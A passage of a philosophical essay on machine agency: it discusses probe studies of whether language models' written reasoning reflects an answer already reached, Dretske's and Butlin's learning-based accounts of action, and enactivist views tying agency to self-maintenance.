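A language model also produces each word or fragment in a single pass. But many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each pass takes in the output of earlier passes, so a model can do more computation on a harder problem. The reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which would be signs of hesitation in a person. Whether they are signs of hesitation in a model depends on whether its answer is still open when it starts writing, since a judge at a show trial can also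 write pages of careful argument for a verdict already decided.

Researchers investigate this with probes, small classifiers that learn to extract information from a network's internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activity just before the reasoning begins, average it separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and take the difference between the two averages. They then score new questions by how closely the activity aligns with that difference. If the scores predict the answers, the activity contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

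*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, handled easy and hard questions, each with four options. The easy set, MMLU-Redux, mostly tests recall, while the hard set, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science problems. At various points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

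On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the reader of the text could predict the answer. On the hard questions, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one, so on hard questions the reader's accuracy rose almost as fast as the probe's. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the easy set and 30 per cent on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

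The forced answers bear most directly on the third condition. On an easy question, a model usually gives the same answer even without most of its reasoning, so any weighing of options in the text makes no difference. On a hard question, stopping the model early often changes its answer. This shows that the extra computation matters, but not that the model is comparing options, since it might be working step by step towards a single answer. Difficulty also depends on the model. In a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance even on the recall questions.

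In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of whether to call a tool, such as a function that changes a device's volume. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. A probe predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning. It scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and then recovered. The prediction made before reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

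The model may still have been undecided when the probe predicted its choice. You might predict that a friend will order fish before she opens the menu, but she may read it and choose something else. In up to a fifth of cases, the probe's prediction changed while the model was writing.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the models' choices directly. They took the average difference in activity between cases with and without a tool call, and added or subtracted this direction while the model ran. At full strength, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of choices when the models reasoned first, depending on the model, the requests and whether the direction was added or subtracted. A direction taken from an unrelated task reversed no choices.

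In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model replied that it could not play the song. The altered model noted that the tool was for volume, then gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so. Its argument seems to have been fitted to a result that something else had imposed, as in a show trial.

However, the researchers kept applying the change throughout the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the state before the first word settles the outcome. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push into a tool call when it reasoned first (on one set of requests, 62 per cent of cases against 29 per cent without reasoning). Reasoning may have given the change more steps in which to take effect, in which case the choice was still open during those steps.

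Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, suggest that a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next option the model is about to name. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97 per cent of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, however, the final answer was easier to detect than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they cannot say which of these caused the difference.

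They also found strong evidence that writing out reasoning can matter. Llama-3.1-8B got 18 per cent of the puzzles right when it had to answer directly, no better than chance, and 51 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. In an exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the internal state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. Apparently, an alternative that a model names can have little effect on its choice.

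A more direct test would be to rewrite the reasoning to favour a different answer and check whether the model follows it. Earlier work by Lanham and others, cited by Han and colleagues, found that how much an answer depends on the reasoning varies with the model and the task. It therefore seems wrong to say that language models in general do or do not hesitate. The same model may meet the third condition on a hard problem but not on an easy one.

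### Holding back

Steward holds that agents can refrain from acting, so it matters what refraining would be in a machine. The conditions on hesitation suggest that a system refrains from an action if it compared that action with an alternative, did not take it, and would have taken it had the comparison come out differently. Doing nothing is not enough, since a switched-off thermostat does not refrain from heating the room. A Go program can refrain in a small way, because it can pass instead of placing a stone, and its search can compare passing with the other moves.

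Asking for confirmation is only sometimes a form of refraining. A program that displays "Are you sure?" before every deletion is no different from the thermostat with a five-minute timer. But another program might estimate the chance that it has picked the wrong file. If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, and asking always prevents the mistake, then asking is better whenever that chance is above 1 per cent. A program that works this out and acts on the result is holding back because it has compared deleting with asking.

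Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a theory of when an assistant should act. In his model, each of the system's standing commitments has a level of readiness, λ, and the situation sets a threshold, ϑ. The threshold rises with risk, uncertainty and how disruptive an interruption would be, and falls with urgency. When λ > ϑ for some commitment, the system selects a permitted response, which may be to wait or do nothing. When no commitment's readiness exceeds the threshold, the system makes no selection. Ferreira therefore distinguishes deliberate restraint from inactivity, although both may look the same from outside.

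In his example, an assistant overhears its user agree to send a report by Friday. It drafts an outline, leaves the sending to the user, and waits for a pause in the conversation before mentioning any of this. Only the waiting is refraining by the definition above. The assistant's rules forbid sending anything without confirmation, so no comparison could have led it to send the report.

Ferreira sets five requirements for being an agent at all: standing intentions, perception of the situation, appraisal of what matters in it, selection within constraints, and revision in the light of feedback. He requires restraint only for what he calls complete agency, so a system that acts only on command can still be an agent. Steward would disagree, because she holds that something that cannot refrain settles nothing and so does not act. Ferreira's position is easier to accept if the system can at least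 choose how to carry out a command, since it then settles something.

Ferreira, who works at the company Wyrde AI, presents a conceptual theory and reports no experiments. He suggests that an observer could use a log of how the system compared readiness with the threshold to tell whether it had held back deliberately. He grants that such records give no direct access to the state that produced the behaviour.

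Evidence about abstention in existing models is thin. In one of the sets of requests that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, the right response to about 14 per cent was to ask for missing information, and to about 17 per cent it was to say that the available tools could not help. The probe sorted responses only into "tool" and "no tool", so it did not distinguish either of these from a direct answer. The "Baby Shark" case shows that researchers can turn an abstention into an action, but not whether the unaltered model had compared the two.

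### What algorithms cannot grasp

Al-Saji would say that all these systems lack something important, because they choose among options that somebody has already defined. Jaton and Lenglet's *Pour une apologie critique de l’agentivité algorithmique* reaches a similar conclusion from Bergson's account of intelligence, though it does not discuss hesitation. They define an algorithm as a function that programmers derive from at least one set of reference data, which pairs inputs with the outputs people want. They credit algorithms with two features of intelligence as Bergson describes it.

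Jaton and Lenglet compare linear regression to a mind in two respects: concentration and the power to relate new data to old. Bergson measured intellectual effort by how well a mind holds to its object and resists distraction. Jaton and Lenglet find a counterpart in linear regression, which uses only a set of points and computes the straight line that fits them best. They accept that no will is involved, and say that the algorithm concentrates because of how people built it. Once the regression has its line, it can relate new data to old by placing a new input on that line, much as a trained face detector can find faces in new photographs.

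The limit, they argue, is that algorithms cannot grasp what is fluid or indeterminate, because they depend on elements that people have defined in advance. Their example is a face detector, which may fail when a picture is distorted or the light is unusual. This is weak evidence, since the colour network described earlier coped with several different lights, and people also make mistakes in unusual conditions. Such failures vary between networks and do not point to a limit on algorithms in general.

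Jaton and Lenglet intend their definition to cover deep networks and language models, but their examples are linear regression and face detection, neither of which searches. They mention finding the shortest path only once, in a list. Tree search is a better example of concentration than regression, because it directs a limited number of simulations towards the moves that look most promising, but it fits their definition less well. Nobody gave AlphaZero a list of positions with the correct moves. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, its network learns from the results of its own searches and from games it plays against itself. When the search turns from A to B, it departs from what the network had learned because of what it finds in the current position.

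Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "indeterminate" means. If it means that nothing settles in advance which option is best, search can deal with it. But Bergson had in mind something more like a playwright who cannot list the possible plays before writing one. In that sense the limit holds for a Go program, because the rules fix both its possible moves and what counts as winning.

It is less clear that the limit holds for language models, which can write down options nobody has listed. The main experiments on written reasoning do not test this, because they asked models to choose between lettered answers, choose between named candidates, or decide whether to call a tool. To test it, researchers would have to give a model a problem with no listed options and check whether an option it formed while reasoning changed what it did next.

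## Learning from the consequences of action

The consequences of an action can change what a system does next. Suppose a rat presses a lever by chance and gets food, but only when a light is on. In time, the rat will press the lever whenever the light comes on. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske used cases like this to argue that an internal state becomes a reason for acting when learning gives it control of a movement because of what the state indicates.

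### Triggering and structuring causes

If nerves and muscles explain why the rat's paw moves, it is not obvious what a reason could add. Dretske answers that the same behaviour can have two different kinds of cause. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates this with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. The structuring cause is that somebody connected the thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace, perhaps to let the dog out in warm weather. This explains why heat opens the door instead of doing something else. Dretske's example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are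 the structuring causes.

The light triggers the rat's movement because learning connected the two. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already indicated the light, since indication in Dretske's sense is only a reliable correlation, such as the one between wide tree rings and good years for growth. But the state had no effect on the paw until training, when it gained control because food came only when the light was on. The fact that the state indicated the light therefore helps to explain why it now causes pressing.

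Dretske says that the state acquires the function of indicating the light in this way, so it can be wrong, for instance if a nerve fault produces it in the dark. He counts such a state as a simple belief, and he identifies a simple desire for food with the rat's tendency to form links that lead to food.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that the state acquires its function only by gaining control of the paw, so the function cannot explain how the state gained control. The earlier correlation explains that. Ludwig also points out that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else you believe and want. The rat's state is linked to only one movement. Lockery and Stich similarly conclude that the account suits conditioned animals better than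 human believers. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics also commonly complained that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how a belief's content contributes to a single act.

Ludwig's point about timing seems correct, and it weakens Dretske's claim that content itself explains behaviour. But one can give up that claim and still hold that a movement is an action only if the system learned to produce it in the right way.

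### A reward that comes later

Butlin (2022) takes this approach in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, but argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, which adjusted the numerical weights in its network. Some pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue any goal.

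For Butlin, the important difference between AlexNet and a reinforcement learner is the feedback they receive. AlexNet was given the correct answer for each picture in training, whereas a reinforcement learner receives a reward that does not specify the best output. A reinforcement learner's output, such as a move in Go, also affects what it faces next, unlike a classifier's label. It can therefore do well by choosing an output that brings no immediate reward but leads to a larger reward later.

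Suppose that option A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while option B gives no immediate reward but leads to a second step with a reward of 3. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A learner that judges each option only by the reward immediately following it will value A at 1 and B at 0, so it will never learn that B is better, however often it tries both.

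Q-learning, a method that Butlin describes, can discover this. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error:

Error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, γ is the discount (here 0.9), and Q(s′, a′) is the program's estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update removes half of the error. On the first try, B brings no reward and its estimate stays at zero, but the second step brings a reward of 3 and its estimate rises to 1.5. On the second try, the error for B is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, so B's estimate rises to about 0.68. On the third try, B's estimate reaches 1.35, which is more than A is worth, and with further tries it approaches 2.7. The program has to try B several times while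 A still looks better, so such programs usually make some of their early choices at random.

A system called DQN combined this method with a deep neural network and learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. DQN could learn to make moves that left the score unchanged at the time but were necessary for reaching high scores later.

Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it contributes to success over a whole episode, for instance by making later rewards available.

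This definition excludes some systems that computer scientists call agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best faces the same machines whatever it does, so it cannot improve its later situation. A planning program that searches a model supplied by its programmers may choose B at once, but it has learned nothing. A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions might therefore meet the conditions on hesitation without being an agent in Butlin's sense. AlphaZero would qualify, because it learned to judge positions from games that its own moves helped to shape.

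Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner. In the two-step example, both systems would choose B. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the later reward shaped its learning, whereas the copy merely learned that "B" was the correct output. This distinction doesn't help predict what the two systems will do, but it matters more for explaining why they choose B, since only the original does so because of what it learned from B's consequences.

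### Searching ahead

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of the environment to search forward can do more than meet the conditions for minimal agency, because they are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons.

Changing the two-step example helps show what forward search adds. Suppose a Q-learner has settled on estimates of 2.7 for B and 3 for the second step, and the reward at the second step then drops to 0.5. With the same update rule and no more random choices, it will choose B five more times before B's estimate falls below 1. A system that searches forward keeps separate records of where B leads and of the reward at the second step. If it records the new reward after one visit, it can calculate that B is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and switch to A immediately.

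The forward searcher has something like Davidson's pair of attitudes: a belief about what B leads to and a preference for more reward. It combines them when it chooses. It also partly avoids Ludwig's objection about the insult, because the same record of where B leads can support choosing B on one occasion and A on another. Dretske would say the rat has a reason too, but his account does not require the rat to represent that pressing will bring food.

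*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency by treating the ability to model what would result from one's actions as essential to it. This would apparently exclude the simple Q-learner. Butlin's more graded view seems preferable, because the Q-learner chooses B on the basis of what B has led to in the past, even though it cannot represent where B leads.

### Control and practice

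The debate about free will led Hans Briegel and Thomas Müller to see learning as important. If a system's movements depend partly on chance, it is hard to see how they could be up to the system. In 2015 Briegel and Müller used a program called projective simulation to argue that agency is nevertheless compatible with indeterminism.

As Räz (2016) explains in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, the program's memory is a network of "clips", which are fragments of past experience. An input activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and this random walk continues until it triggers an output. The program can therefore replay and recombine past experience before it acts. Rewards change the probabilities of moving from one clip to another.

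In one test, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves that way, and the program has to block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the arrows have no meaning for the program. Suppose every link between an arrow and a move starts with a weight of 1, and each successful block adds 1 to the link the program used. When shown an arrow, the program follows one of that arrow's links with a probability equal to the link's share of their total weight. The probability of responding correctly to the right arrow is then 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success with that arrow and 3/4 after two. Chance still affects each move, but the probabilities now depend on the program's own history. For this reason, Briegel and Müller propose that we consider the program an agent.

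Räz argues that the lesson does not depend on indeterminism, because a deterministic computer can emulate the same program. In his view, agency requires control, which a system can acquire only by learning, as its designers gradually hand it over. He claims that learning is necessary for agency, but not that it is sufficient. If the attacker chooses each arrow regardless of the program's earlier moves, the program cannot improve its later situation, so Butlin's reason for excluding the slot-machine learner seems to apply to the program too.

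In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer draw on Gilbert Ryle to make a related distinction between mere dispositions and abilities. A vase's fragility is a mere disposition, which it has because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it. Sitting on command is an ability, which a dog has only because it has practised and gradually loses without further practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer group a chess program built from fixed logical rules with the vase, because it will not adapt even if the same strategy defeats it repeatedly. Reinforcement learners are closer to the dog, because they acquire their capacities through feedback from their environment.

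Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as *intentionally* attempting something and adjusting in response to feedback. A program that starts by producing random outputs does not obviously intend anything, so the description seems to presuppose the agency it is meant to reveal. If we drop the intention, AlexNet's training also begins to look like practice. Butlin's test avoids this problem because it depends only on what the learning process is sensitive to.

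### Frozen weights and chosen rewards

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough and then run it with fixed weights. One could argue that it then stops being an agent, because it can no longer learn from what it does. Ryle held that someone exercising a skill, as opposed to a habit, is still learning, so he would probably say that a Go network with fixed weights has only very elaborate habits. Kasirzadeh and McGeer identify several differences between machine and human abilities, including that the machine's need no upkeep, and call the machine's abilities "blended".

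Butlin replies that an output is an action if the right kind of process led the system to produce it. A system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its outputs, and it remains one after training ends. This seems reasonable, since a person who could no longer learn would still act on what they already knew.

But if agency depends on a history of learning, an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first, as Butlin accepts. Ludwig uses a similar case to argue against Dretske that even if we were convinced someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their behaviour by their reasons. Ludwig's intuition seems stronger than any argument that learning is necessary, at least for creatures as complex as people. Copies of a trained network are less of a problem for Butlin. Engineers copy the weights because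 of what the original learned to do, so the original's history still helps to explain the copy's outputs.

Another objection is that designers choose the reward, so the goal is theirs and not the system's. But a bird that learns to eat red pellets did not choose to find them palatable either. DQN's designers made the game score its reward, and DQN learned which moves would raise the score. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. Those who tie agency to self-maintenance can still reply that food matters to the bird, while the score does not matter to DQN.

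### Language models

Developers train language models first by prediction and then, often, by reinforcement. During prediction training, the text supplies the correct next word, and the model's guess does not affect which text it sees. When the model later writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but prediction training gave it no chance to learn to exploit that effect. Butlin therefore denies that models trained only by prediction are agents.

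He mentions that InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, then learned by reinforcement from people's judgements of its replies, but does not say whether this made it an agent. By his criterion, the answer seems to depend on what we count as one output. If each word is an output, early words change the input for later ones and the reward comes at the end, as with option B. If the whole reply is one output and the next prompt does not depend on it, the model is more like the slot-machine learner.

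It seems more natural to count smaller steps as actions when a model reasons in writing. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* describes reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and illustrates this with a puzzle in which Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, and the model must work out how many sisters Martin has. The model first writes that there are three girls in total. If training rewards only the final answer, that sentence receives no reward itself, but it makes the right answer easier to reach.

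Similarly, a model might ask "Which file do you mean?" before deleting anything. If training scores each reply separately by whether it completes the task, the question receives no credit and the model will tend to stop asking it. If training scores the whole conversation, the model can learn that asking leads to better results, and asking would then be an action by Butlin's standard.

The model could also have learned to ask the same question in the first stage of training, because people often ask such questions in the text that models learn to predict. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the model asks it before and after reinforcement learning, and by checking whether it asks more often when asking helps. A single model might therefore produce some outputs that are actions and others that are not.

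## Self-maintenance and goals of one's own

A bird dies if it cannot find food, but DQN is not harmed by losing at Atari. Some enactivists, who explain minds by the way living things keep themselves in existence, think this difference determines which of the two is an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde worked out the best-known version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They reviewed definitions from computer science, robotics and biology, and found that these share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They then asked what each part of this description requires.

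### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

An agent has to be an individual. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody uses them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must instead mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

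The regress shows that some boundaries must exist without observers, but not that only self-producing things have them. Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes all the other parts more probable, and he points out that soap bubbles fit this definition. Robots presumably do too, since the presence of a left wheel makes a right wheel more probable. The requirement of self-production therefore needs some other support.

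An agent must also be the source of what it does, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining it by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it have nearly the same physical interaction with the air and the water. They settled on a weaker idea, which they express in three equations (slightly simplified here):

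dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, and each changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry comes from p, a condition that governs how the two affect each other. A diver who jumps causes p to change from solid ground to free fall, while a person who slips undergoes the same change without causing it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition like p or as part of S or E, so their asymmetry is open to the objection that Bruineberg and colleagues raised against Markov blankets.

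The remaining condition is normativity. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an action can fail by the agent's own standard, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors serve no goal of theirs, so they are not actions. All three conditions are necessary. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth meets its needs, but the cat is the one acting.

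### A bacterium and a robot

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the molecules that make up the bacterium, including those in the membrane that separates it from the water. The same metabolism makes sugar good for the bacterium and some other chemicals bad for it. The bacterium changes its exposure to sugar and these other chemicals by altering how it rotates its flagella, the filaments that propel it.

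Barandiaran and colleagues specify that a cell's swimming must depend on its metabolism. If the swimming mechanism runs the same way whatever the rest of the cell needs, it resembles a reflex. They leave open how to classify reflexes that happen to be useful.

A warehouse robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20 per cent seems to look after itself, and it has some claim to asymmetry because it changes its own situation by driving. But it does not make or repair its parts, which stay together just as well when it is switched off. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a robot counts as one thing because its parts are bolted together and because people judge its performance as a whole, but neither makes it an individual in their sense. It also fails on normativity, because an engineer chose the 20 per cent threshold and a flat battery does the robot no lasting damage, since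 someone can recharge it later.

### Why survival might set a standard

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it consists of. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the enzymes and the membrane that those reactions need to continue. Enactivists call such systems precarious, because each process would run down if cut off from the others. Unlike a rock, a cell lasts only if it keeps doing certain things. Enactivists infer from this that there is something the cell *ought* to do, whether or not anyone is observing it.

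This inference is too quick, because a candle flame also lasts only if it keeps drawing up wax, and nobody thinks that a flame ought to do so. Di Paolo's (2005) idea of adaptivity helps to separate the two cases. An adaptive system registers that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and does something to reverse the drift. Suppose a cell will die when its energy store reaches 0, and the store has dropped from 10 to 6. If self-production is the only standard, nothing has gone wrong yet, because the cell is still producing itself. An adaptive cell responds to the drop by searching for sugar, and stops searching when its store recovers. Things can therefore go better or worse for an adaptive cell while it is alive, and its response has a beginning and an end, as an action does.

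In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama derive more specific standards from how an organism's parts depend on one another. The heart ought to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the other organs rely on it. Millikan would appeal instead to what hearts did for our ancestors. Barandiaran and Rama appeal only to how the body is organised now, so unlike Butlin, they can say that the replica formed in a swamp would have goals from the start.

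### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure meaning by its connection to survival. A system's state may be correlated with its surroundings in many ways. To find which correlations matter to the system, they imagine scrambling some of them and checking how well the system then maintains its own existence over a chosen period.

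They measure this by entropy, which is low when a system is almost certain to be in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of many. A system's "viability" is the negative of its entropy at the end of the period, so it measures how well the system holds together, which is not quite the same as how long it lives.

Suppose a bird remembers which of four equally likely trees it hid its winter food in, which is 2 bits of information. It also remembers whether a nearby fence is red or white, which is 1 more bit. In winter it has the strength to search only one tree. To simplify the calculation, we treat all living birds as being in one state and dead birds as spread evenly over eight states of decay.

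With its memory intact the bird always survives, and its entropy at the end of winter is 0. Now scramble the memory by moving birds at random between forests. Each bird has a 1 in 4 chance of searching the right tree, and the entropy rises to about 3.06 bits:

¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¾ log₂ 8 ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 + 2.25

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the drop in viability, 3.06 bits, the value of the information. If each bird's memory still narrows the choice to the right pair of trees, half the birds survive and the entropy is 2.5 bits. If only the memory of the fence is scrambled, every bird survives. The amount of *semantic* information is the least that must be left intact for viability not to fall. Here that is the 2 bits about the tree, so the bit about the fence is not semantic information for the bird.

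Kolchinsky and Wolpert expect the value to be low for rocks and hurricanes. Swapping rocks between fields does not make them crumble faster, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean carries on much as before. The value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

However, low entropy is an imperfect stand-in for survival. With a thousand trees instead of four, nearly all the birds with scrambled memories would die. If the cold then left every dead bird in the same frozen state, the entropy would be only about 0.01 bits, and the measure would hardly register the loss. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow researchers to choose a different viability function, such as the number of living birds. But then the researcher has decided what counts as the system's continued existence, and the measure was meant to identify what matters to the system without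 an outsider choosing the goal.

### Habits that sustain themselves

People go on hunger strike, so survival cannot be the standard for everything they do. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by holding that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because a self-maintaining network could be made of something other than chemical reactions. The main alternative they suggest is a network of habits.

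Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which water cuts deeper as it flows, so that more water follows. Acting on a habit strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that produce it, and sometimes rearranges the surroundings to suit it. They consider a single habit more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits support one another, each can help or harm the rest, and the network as a whole needs certain conditions to continue. For example, a hunger striker's refusal of food may fit a way of life that eating would betray.

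Within such a network, they describe a goal-directed act as one that begins in relation to a goal, adjusts when something interferes, and ends when the agent registers success. If the agent has not succeeded, it persists or gives up for a reason that makes sense given its other goals. An error is a failure of coordination among habits and goals. Their example is a well-known mistake. After finding a toy several times under cloth A, an infant will often reach for A again even though it has just watched someone hide the toy under cloth B. The habit of reaching for A, which used to serve the goal of getting the toy, now conflicts with that goal.

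This version might include machines, and Barandiaran and colleagues see it as an opportunity for robotics. A robot would need patterns of movement that grew stronger with use, faded without it and depended on one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not meet this requirement, because the reward determines which patterns grow stronger. A trained network with fixed weights is even further from meeting it, because nothing the network does changes its connections.

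However, even a large number of habits might not make an agent. If one habit is like a parasite, a hundred habits that sustain one another might be like a colony of parasites. Barandiaran and Rama would answer that mutual dependence makes the network of habits an individual, as it does with the reactions in a cell. This answer is consistent, but someone who doubts that a self-sustaining set of reactions has goals will have the same doubt about a self-sustaining set of habits.

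### Intelligence without agency

Facal reports that, at the Montreal symposium in 2026, Barandiaran suggested understanding current AI as intelligence without agency. This reverses the view of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had called systems like GPT "agency without intelligence". For Floridi, an agent only has to be able to act without outside control.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that language models do not meet the individuality condition for agency, because people build and maintain them, and the models' own activity neither produces them nor even directly affects them. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed network that processes it, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever the program.

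On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the standard a model learns to meet comes from a training procedure outside it, and that the model has nothing at stake in meeting it. They add that a model can identify its mistakes when someone asks, but never notices them unprompted. This last claim is now weak, since models that write out their reasoning often stop and revise a step without being asked. But their argument doesn't depend on it, because if a model's standards come entirely from training, so does its standard for what counts as a mistake.

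They think models partly satisfy interactional asymmetry. A model responds to a prompt, but it also processes its own output as it goes, and added memory and tools give it more influence over what it responds to next.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models' outputs look purposeful because the models learn from text written by people with purposes, so the outputs have the structure of purposeful behaviour. They add that further training keeps the outputs within limits that people find acceptable. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". In their terminology, adding two numbers is a "task" whether a person or a calculator does it, but it is an action for the person and an operation for the calculator.

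Their conclusion is about *autonomous* agency and depends on self-maintenance. It is compatible with the finding that some of a model's outputs meet Butlin's standard, unless only one account uses the word "agent" legitimately.

### Whether a cell can be wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), deny that a single cell can have norms. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000 and then writes 1004. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on as before, since he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". Any behaviour fits some rule on some interpretation. If the pupil's own inclination settled what was correct, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and he could never make a mistake. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that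 norms require a community whose members can correct one another.

They say that a cell has only dispositions, like sugar's disposition to dissolve in water. They contrast it with a heavy smoker who stops after his doctor warns him. He is still disposed to smoke, but a norm now restrains him, and nothing comparable could restrain a bacterium. They argue that when a cell dies, we cannot even tell whether its behaviour was at fault or its environment was hostile.

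Critics also accuse enactivists of arguing in a circle, because on the enactivist account agents become individuals through their actions, and actions count as actions because of the individual's norms. The full definition in *Defining Agency* largely avoids this circularity because it starts from processes that depend on one another and would otherwise run down, which can be identified without mentioning action or norms.

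The point about hostile environments is also doubtful. If we put a normal bacterium and the mutant that swims away from food into the same dish, and only the mutant starves, it starves because of its behaviour. The enactivist can also appeal to adaptivity, since a cell with a falling energy store can respond well or badly long before it dies.

But these replies show only that a cell can succeed or fail, which Heras-Escribano and colleagues already accept. They agree that its behaviour can be called goal-directed, but object to calling it correct or incorrect. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple systems, so when the aim is to define minimal agency, much of the dispute is about a word. The dispute becomes substantial if an enactivist wants to argue from a cell's needs to the claim that it has states *about* sugar, because such states would have to be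 correct or incorrect.

The infant is a better case for the enactivist. If it lifts cloth A, finds nothing and goes on looking, something that seemed right has turned out wrong, and no one had to correct the infant. Heras-Escribano and colleagues could reply that the infant has only failed and does not yet grasp that it made a mistake. That is plausible for a young infant, but it requires much more for a norm than most accounts of agency need.

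### Goals that come from outside

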